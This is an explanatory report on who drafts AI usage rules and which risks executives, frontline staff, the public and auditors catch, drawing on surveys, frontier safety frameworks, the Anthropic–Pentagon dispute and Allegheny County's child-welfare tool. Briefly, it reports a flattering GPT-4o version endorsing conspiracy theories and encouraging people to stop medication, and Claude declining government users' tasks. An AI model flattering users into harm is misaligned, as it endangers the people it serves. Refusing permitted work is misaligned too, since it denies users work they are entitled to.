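# Who writes AI usage rules, and which risks each group of authors catches or misses

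## What AI usage rules are and who writes them today

An organisation's AI usage rules set out in writing what people may use artificial intelligence for, who may use it, with which data and under what checks. Such rules are new. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in early 2023 only 10% of US employers had any policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. By 2024 the share was 44%, according to the *2024 AI C-Suite Survey Report* (2024) by Littler, a US employment law firm that questioned more than 330 executives. The need for them has kept growing. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 47% of US employees told the pollster Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, and another fifth did not know whether it had.

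The people who might write these rules differ in position, meaning whether they direct an AI system, use it, are subject to it or inspect it. A hospital manager and a nurse, for example, may worry about different sentences in the same draft. The dispute over authorship is about whether such differences exist and whether they affect the harm AI causes.

### Four examples

The most familiar rules are those employers set for staff who use chatbots at work. Among the executives in Littler's survey whose organisation had such a policy, 74% said employees had to follow it, 23% said it contained only guidelines, and 3% said it banned generative AI outright. Some 55% allowed only approved tools, 52% required staff to clear their uses with a manager, 47% required them to do so with a central AI group, and 21% restricted the technology to certain groups of employees. Littler gives the example of a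 rule against putting confidential information into ChatGPT.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has rules of a different sort for its child-welfare hotline, where call screeners decide whether a report of possible neglect deserves an investigation. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores, from 1 to 20, how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it defaults to no investigation. Intake supervisors may override either default, and regularly do. The investigator who takes the case never sees the score. People chose each of these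 cutoffs, and a family with a score of 17 gets different treatment from a family with an 18.

Many organisations buy their AI from a company that sets terms for what customers may do with its models. These terms are called a supplier usage policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's usage policies as covering how people should use ChatGPT and the API, the connection through which other firms build OpenAI's models into their products. A retailer that builds a customer-service assistant on the API must therefore follow OpenAI's policies as well as its own rules.

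The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024, is an example of the fourth kind, a company's written standards for what its chatbot may say. Meta has had such standards too. Neither users nor the businesses building on the model can switch off the Model Spec's hard rules, which rule out help with making a bomb. Its defaults apply only until someone asks for something else, so a user can generally get the model to mock them. In one worked example, a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and the model should write it without moralizing about tobacco. These rules govern the model's conduct rather than the user's, but they determine what everyone who uses the product can get from it, so who wrote them matters just as much.

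### Five stages, several pairs of hands

None of these documents has a single author, because writing rules takes several steps. Someone chooses the scope, meaning which systems and dangers the rules will cover. Different people may then draft, approve, enforce and revise the rules.

IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) documents in detail the case of Randstad, an international recruitment company. In 2018 its legal and data protection department saw that machine learning might cause legal problems and brought in the IT department. By 2019 the two had a first set of AI principles. Today a working group handles daily operations, a steering committee confirms every update to the AI policy, and a Data Ethics Advisory Board looks at ethical issues. The lawyers ended up in charge largely because they had raised the subject first. This accident probably tilted the scope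 of the rules toward legal questions, since lawyers tend to present an issue to management as a legal one.

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from different functions across the company approves the final version. The people who train and test the models are then responsible for enforcing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its products do not yet fully match the document.

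Allegheny County divided the work further. Its leadership drove the screening policies, with input from frontline staff and the department's own data analysis. The county developed the model with an outside researcher, Rhema Vaithianathan, and separately hired a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to examine how the tool had changed the screeners' work, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Supervisors also rewrote the rules to some extent by overriding them. In the tool's early period, a score of 18 or more nominally made an investigation mandatory, but supervisors overrode that requirement in about a quarter of cases with such scores.

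Ordinary employers leave even more to individual employees. Two thirds of the executives whose companies have a policy told Littler that they enforce it by setting expectations and relying on employees to meet them. Fewer than half (43%) carry out audits or reviews, and 5% do nothing to track or enforce the policy.

### Who owns the rules, and who knows them

The IAPP report has the most detailed figures on who is responsible for AI governance. IAPP is the professional association for privacy specialists, and its partner Credo AI sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered the survey in spring 2024. When asked which function has primary responsibility for AI governance, 22% named privacy, 22% legal and compliance, 17% IT, 10% data governance, 6% ethics and compliance, and 5% security, while nobody named human resources.

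The privacy figure is likely too high. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, admitted in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", and added that no consistent model exists yet. Privacy staff do handle much of the work, though. In IAPP's jobs report for 2025–26, 68% of them had taken on AI governance duties. The sample is less likely to explain the absence of human resources, which seldom leads on the rules employees have to follow. CIPD, the British professional body for that field, also observes that other departments often lead AI decisions.

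Henley Business School's World of Work Institute surveyed 2,900 full-time UK workers in 2026. Its *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that 60% said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they were unsure, down from 68% a year earlier. Because that figure includes workers who were unsure, the true share of workplaces without rules must be lower than 60%. Still, workers who can't tell whether guidelines exist are hardly following them. Employers' answers to a CIPD survey also point to a slow spread of rules, with 31% having worked on a generative AI policy in the previous 12 months, up from 16% two years before.

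There is less evidence on whether employers consult staff. Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers, recommends clear AI policies and consultation with workers and their representatives. The best available figures come from *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), a survey by the campaigning platform Organise of 2,000 of its own users. Of these, 51.5% said they had no say in decisions about AI at work and found out afterwards, and 22.2% said they did not have much say. Another 9.1% said their employer asked for their views, and 8.1% said they were involved in the decisions. Organise's users are presumably more dissatisfied with work than most people, and the question covered AI decisions in general rather than usage rules specifically, so the exact shares are unreliable. The survey does distinguish between being asked for views and being involved in decisions, which employers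 tend to treat as the same.

Executives are more likely than office workers to think their organisation's AI rules are very clear. In March 2026, Okta, which sells login and identity security and stands to gain when companies worry about it, commissioned a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 65% of the executives called their organisation's AI usage policies very clear, compared with 43% of the workers. The two groups were not necessarily colleagues, so part of the gap may reflect differences between firms. A simpler explanation is that many of the executives were in effect rating their own work, since 91% of them led or oversaw teams responsible for AI implementation, governance, security or strategy.

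IT staff are less optimistic. IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren't confident employees know AI policies* reports on a trade publication's 2026 survey of 241 IT staff. In it, 35% had little or no confidence that colleagues using AI knew the rules, and 12% were very confident.

Senior leaders also disagree about what their organisations' AI policies require. In Littler's 2024 survey, 84% of chief executives and heads of human resources believed that their policy required employees to read and acknowledge it, compared with 57% of chief lawyers. Similarly, 66% of the first group believed that staff had to clear uses with a manager, compared with 30% of the lawyers. A smaller poll of 116 respondents, which the consultancy Pearl Meyer ran in May and June 2026, found similar disagreement about who has authority over AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that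 34% of senior executives at or below the chief executive's level said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 57% of the managers beneath them. The percentages are rough because each group was small, but they fit Littler's finding that leaders within some organisations would describe the same policy differently.

### Four possible authors

Executives write the AI usage rules in most organisations today. These are senior managers and the legal, security, compliance and policy staff who draft for them. Their main claim to write the rules is that they answer for the whole organisation. Frontline users are the staff who work with an AI system's output day to day, such as caseworkers, nurses or journalists. They know how the system behaves in practice, including in uses nobody approved. Affected publics are people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they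 use it, such as benefit claimants or patients. Their claim is that the system's mistakes harm them. An external auditor is a person or body outside the organisation that examines its AI systems or rules against a stated standard. Its claim is that it is independent of the other groups.

All four have some connection with the Allegheny tool, though to different degrees. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services credits its leadership, frontline staff and data analyses with shaping the screening policies, and does not mention parents there.

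The standard way to describe degrees of involvement comes from *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in the US government's Model Cities programme, one of several federal schemes that required officials to involve poor residents in planning. She arranged what she had seen on eight rungs according to how much power people had over the outcome. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to educate or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because people may hear, speak and even sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have power only on the top three rungs. They negotiate with officials in a partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, and run the programme under citizen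 control.

Arnstein describes a case in Providence, Rhode Island, where elected residents noticed that a plan put four playgrounds for small children in the white half of a neighbourhood and two in the black half. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. In surveys, a favourite method of consultation, poor mothers kept asking for playgrounds. Arnstein suspected they would have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

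For AI usage rules, the important distinction on Arnstein's ladder of participation is between the fifth rung, where consultation ends, and the sixth, where a binding say begins. Consultation here means that the organisation asks people for their views, including through advisory boards, but keeps the decision. A binding say is a right to approve, block or change a rule, and the organisation cannot set that right aside at will.

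OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a large consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Staff turned the disagreements into proposals for internal review, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants did bring about changes, but they did not choose the prompts or see the final proposals, and they had no recourse when OpenAI rejected an idea.

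Arnstein thought the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that real life might need 150 rungs. She also left out the obstacles to climbing it, including officials' resistance to sharing power and the difficulty of organising a group that represents a neighbourhood. A more important limit for this report is that the ladder ranks arrangements by who holds power, so an arrangement can rank high and still produce bad rules.

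The four groups' claims therefore turn on questions that the ladder cannot answer:

- Do people in different positions see different risks? If they would all list the same ones, leaving the drafting to executives costs little.
- Does a seat at the table change the rules, or do organisations collect the views and carry on?
- Once a seat does carry power, can interested parties take over the process? The usual name for this is capture, the bending of rule-making towards the interests of those whom the rules should constrain.
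- Does wider involvement reduce harm? People may deserve a binding say on grounds of fairness alone, but that is a different argument from one about safety and needs different evidence.

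## The case for executives and their specialist staff

The case for leaving AI usage rules to executives begins with liability. When an AI system leaks patient records, regulators and courts pursue the organisation, and its senior managers have to explain what happened. A nurse who helped draft the rules would not pay the fine. A California law, SB-53, requires large AI developers to publish their rules for managing their models' gravest risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the law sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its published rules.

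Executives can also enforce a rule. They sign the contracts with suppliers, decide which tools the IT department installs, and can discipline staff. Many don't use that authority; most of the employers in Littler's survey relied on employees to comply. But the other possible authors mostly lack these powers, so a rule drafted by a staff committee or a patients' panel depends on somebody who has them agreeing to carry it out.

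Another argument is that executives know what is happening across departments. A caseworker may know how a system behaves better than anyone at head office, but is unlikely to know what the supplier's contract says or whether another office has had the same trouble. According to Stelling and colleagues, when a test shows a dangerous capability in one of Amazon's models, the result goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The people who would have to fix the problem, secure the model and defend the decision therefore all learn of it at the same time.

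Executives can also act quickly. In February 2026 the US government gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, three days to change its terms. Anthropic's chief executive answered in two. A company that had to consult its users first could hardly have answered that fast.

Finally, some risks are dangerous to describe. A developer that discovers its model can help someone make a pathogen can't circulate the transcript for comment. In its published rules, Microsoft promises to share information about each model's risks while taking care not to spread anything hazardous. Anthropic has promised to share worrying findings about weapons with government safety institutes and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The danger of spreading such information is a good reason to keep the details of a test among a few people, but a weaker reason for executives to write the rule alone, because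 a trusted outsider could read the same transcript.

### Rules for the most dangerous models

The rules executives have written for catastrophic risks are public, so anyone can check what they cover and what they leave out. AI developers call these documents frontier safety frameworks. They govern the company's own conduct, especially when it may develop or release a model. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

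Under most frameworks, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and promises to have stronger safeguards in place if a model crosses a set threshold. These safeguards may protect the model from theft, stop customers from misusing it, or keep it from acting against its developers' intentions. If the company cannot provide them, it should stop development or release until it can.

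Senior people approve these documents and decide what happens under them. Anthropic's board approves its framework, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about individual models. The company also consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the board, about policy changes. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind once named the three internal councils that might be involved, but a later version of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

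Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The companies wrote most precisely about security. Amazon gave it nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse, and the median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%. The frameworks concentrate on known dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for unidentified risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI had done better in an earlier version of its framework, in which it set up a workstream to find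 new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

The results on oversight were poor as well. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, described a board committee with clear responsibility for AI risk, and each scored 90% on that criterion. Anthropic scored 25%, and the remaining nine scored 10% or less. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of the people managing the risk.

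Outside review is more common but narrow. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises an external audit every year. Anthropic promises one about as often, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI asks outsiders to test its security and safeguards but does not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework. None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

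These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the assessors, so the assessors partly set the standard they applied. But companies could have scored much higher. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

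Executives can change the rules they write. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the risk it adds with the risk competitors' models already pose. Neither company published a clear justification. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell short, and explained its reasons at length. The assessment mentions that change, but its scores still give Anthropic credit for the promise.

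### Anthropic and the Department of War

A frontier safety framework binds only the company that writes it, but a usage policy also binds customers. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's usage policy, objecting to two limits that the company's executives had placed on Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department's version of the usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human in the loop. According to the U.S. District Court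 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, exchanged draft terms by email.

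Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose government systems to spying or sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to security.

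Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

In early March the Department issued formal designations under two laws. Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. One, which also covered Trump's and Hegseth's orders, went to Judge Rita Lin in California. The other went directly to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

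Lin suspended the government's measures while she considered the case, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Officials had since backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the military installed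 them. They had also kept negotiating after the ban with the company they had portrayed as a saboteur, telling it "we are very close here". MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, adds that the ruling did not require the Department to use Claude and left it free to drop Anthropic by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in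 May, she had called the Department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

Because the courts applied different laws, both decisions could take effect. The Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear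 it, since the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a supplier or a government set the limits?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority decided whether the government had acted lawfully, not the wider question of who should set limits on military AI.

The case for officials starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Such a veto could endanger an operation even if the supplier intended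 no sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit majority shared this worry about dependence. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Claude had declined tasks from government users more than once, and Anthropic and the Department had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Amodei, however, said in February that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

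Lin found that Anthropic has no back door, but this only partly resolves the concern. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, and the model will keep refusing them without any further access by the developer. However, Lin's ruling describes only one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

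Anthropic based its case mainly on its knowledge of the models. Amodei told the Department that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, including where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets. He offered to help improve the technology, but the Department did not accept.

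The government's argument about opacity helps him here. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. If so, the Department has even more reason to listen when a developer says its product will fail at a particular job. The D.C. Circuit judges drew a different lesson at the May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability, along with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify excluding it. But that reasoning applies to every supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

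Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies may buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and can do this for very large numbers of people. A promise to stay within the law therefore protects people less than it used to.

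The two limits should be considered separately. Whether Claude can reliably pick targets is largely a technical question, and the people who trained and tested it are well placed to answer. Their objection could also be temporary, because Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. How far a government may watch its citizens is mostly a question about rights. Anthropic also raised a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but building a language model gives a company no special authority over privacy law. Officials have a better democratic claim to decide this question, but the limit would restrain their own power, so a legislature would be a more suitable author than either the Department or Anthropic.

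The strength of Thayer's objection also depends on whether the buyer can switch suppliers. Anthropic repeatedly acknowledged that the Department could choose another supplier, and offered to help it move. By June 2026, Michael said, the Department had completed about two thirds of the switch to competitors, with OpenAI's and Google's models going onto its classified networks. A supplier's refusal falls far short of a veto when the customer can replace that supplier within months. The objection would be much stronger if a single company had the only usable model.

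### Do executives discount the risks that cost them most?

The main objection to letting executives write the rules is that they profit from using or selling AI and lose money when a rule slows that down. Even honest executives may therefore underrate a danger if fixing it would disrupt their plans. An often-cited example is OpenAI's 2025 release of an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model, which it soon withdrew.

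The frontier frameworks fit this objection fairly well. Companies tend to be vague where a firm promise would hurt them most. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and all score below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. Some describe security in detail, but security protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public.

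A more innocent explanation, from Stelling and colleagues, is that security teams can borrow established methods while much of AI safety is still under development. That may explain the thin plans against losing control of a model, but it doesn't explain the low governance scores. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had. Yet the median governance score is 20%, while a company that adopted the best commitment found among its peers would score 75%. Risk committees and internal auditors are also the arrangements that would let somebody overrule or embarrass the executives. Some companies may have them but have left them out of the published document.

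Defenders of executives reply that harm also costs companies money. A company that ignores a serious risk may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so its leaders have selfish reasons to take care. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

The legal part of this reply is weak for frontier developers in California. A $1 million fine is small compared with Anthropic's agreement with the Department, which was worth up to $200 million. SB-53 also punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so the safest approach for its lawyers is to promise little and use loose wording. Reputation is probably a stronger incentive, but only for harms that outsiders can see and trace back to the company, and a wrongly refused benefit claim may never reach the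 news.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department is the best evidence that executives don't always give way when a risk is costly to take seriously. Its executives kept two limits knowing that they might lose their military business, and the company says the designation has since cost it billions of dollars. But Anthropic had unusual reasons to hold firm. It had built its public identity on safety, and it told the court that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Executives at hospitals and banks have seldom staked their organisation's reputation on one sentence of its AI policy. Anthropic's limits also applied only to its own product, which the Department had begun replacing with models whose terms other companies' executives had negotiated.

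## The case for the staff who use the systems

Anthropic claimed a say over Claude's military uses because it knew how the model behaves. Nurses, caseworkers and journalists can make a similar claim about the systems they use. Developers learn about a system from tests and managers from reports, but frontline users see what it does with a particular patient or family, and they often have to deal with its mistakes.

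### From the metalworkers' union to UTOPIA

This argument is older than today's AI. Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian mathematician who helped invent object-oriented programming, realised that the software he was developing for companies could harm their workers. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union hired him to lead research into computers from the workers' point of view. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes this as the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers taking part.

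*In Memory of Kristen Nygaard* (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, 2002) describes one of the results. Workers complained that their employer expected more and more weekend overtime, and nobody seemed to know why. The researchers traced the problem to the production control system, whose planning periods ended on Mondays, so workers had to clear any backlog from the week by the end of the weekend. The company had imported the software without modifying it, and no one had noticed this effect. The union got the deadline moved to Thursday.

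The workers noticed the problem first but didn't know its cause. Researchers found the cause because they had time to study the system, and a union got the deadline moved because the employer had to negotiate with it. People who praise frontline knowledge today often forget about the researchers and the union.

The project also produced the first local data agreement between a union and an employer. It gave the union the right to information about computer systems that would affect its members' working conditions, and to take part in developing and introducing those systems. The agreement became the template for a national one between Norway's union confederation and its employers' federation. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) traces the field of that name, in which the people who will use a system help design it, back to this work.

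The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1986, was more ambitious. Nordic graphic workers' unions, with about 120,000 members in printing and newspapers, joined computer scientists to design their own text and image processing tools. Printers and researchers worked together in a laboratory in Stockholm. In 1983 they published a list of what workers should require of new technology, and unions used it in negotiations.

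UTOPIA had unusually strong backing. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), most of its money came from two Swedish state bodies, one of them funded by a payroll tax on employers. A state-owned publisher and newspapers friendly to the labour movement cooperated, and a 1976 law had already given Swedish employees a right to take part in company decisions. Lundin doubts that the project would have happened without this support. Even so, it remained a single demonstration, partly because the unions failed to cooperate with one another. An observer noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than those in Britain and America, though Sweden's labour laws may explain that better than UTOPIA does. An employer that invites six nurses to a workshop on its AI policy is using UTOPIA's method without the conditions that gave the printers influence.

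### What users notice

Frontline users can improve a rule because they see failures that testing missed. Real work includes cases that no tester thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside the workplace. In April 2025, users complained online that ChatGPT, then running an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem before release. The paper also cautions that social media favors faults that make an entertaining post, so a dull fault that affects only a few people may never spread. The same caution applies to staff complaints.

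Staff also know how their colleagues get round a rule. Suppose a hospital forbids doctors to type patients' names into a public chatbot but gives them no approved one. Some doctors will leave out the name and describe the case, but a rare disease and a home town may still identify the patient. A ward nurse could probably have predicted this, while a lawyer at head office might have thought the rule was sound.

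### Overrides in Allegheny County

The best-studied example of frontline judgment is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the screening tool is used only for reports of general risk, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which the county may decide not to investigate. The county held public meetings about the tool, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the county's records had no place for objections to the tool's premise.

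Two well-known studies cover the tool's first version, which combined predictions of a child's removal from home and of a further call to the hotline. When the removal score was high enough to trigger the "mandatory" label, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

A software fault made the first study possible, since nobody could ethically have set up such an experiment with real children. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool scored some families too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and checked how the screeners had responded.

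The screeners relied on more than the score they were shown. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations into the underrated cases led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% for the others.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, modestly below the 66% they investigated among all cases with that label. What callers said may have justified some of the investigations of mislabelled cases.

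De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners could compensate for the tool's errors because they heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Screeners hired in 2026 lack that last advantage because they have never worked without the tool. The original screeners corrected individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault behind them. Similarly, in the Norwegian overtime problem, the people closest to the work saw the effects, but somebody else had to find the cause.

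The second study, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared the screeners' decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. It reported that the workers had cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identity numbers that several children shared, and sent a new dataset. The team repeated the full analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the share of children in discretionary referrals whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

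| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result held up, but people often misread it. The 17.9-point gap comes from a simulation of the tool deciding alone, which never happened in Allegheny County. The simulation assumed an investigation of every child the tool rated high-risk, which would have meant more investigations for both races. With a stricter cutoff, covering only the children with a mandatory label, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' gap, so the choice of cutoff accounts for only part of the difference. The last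 row shows that the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so the workers kept the tool from widening it.

A narrower gap also doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were safer for children. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Accuracy is hard to measure here anyway, because a court is unlikely to remove a child whom the county never investigated.

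Allegheny County says it still uses the tool in screening, but the current model no longer predicts further calls, and the high-risk protocol has replaced the mandatory label. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study that the county commissioned from two Stanford researchers, who compared the period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021. The racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but this change was not statistically significant. The gap in cases opened for services had shrunk by 92%, which was statistically significant. An independent study with a different method found that the investigation gap had shrunk by 46%.

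These findings can be true even if workers also protect families from a biased tool, because a tool that would do worse than people on its own may still improve their decisions when they combine it with other information. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection tool, found that showing workers the score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. A low score for a Black child may have corrected workers' judgment by prompting them to compare that child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

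Staff may also override some scores out of habit. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had no information about its circumstances, and they seldom changed their minds. Their criticisms may well be right, but raising them only when a score contradicts their own judgment is a weak test of the algorithm.

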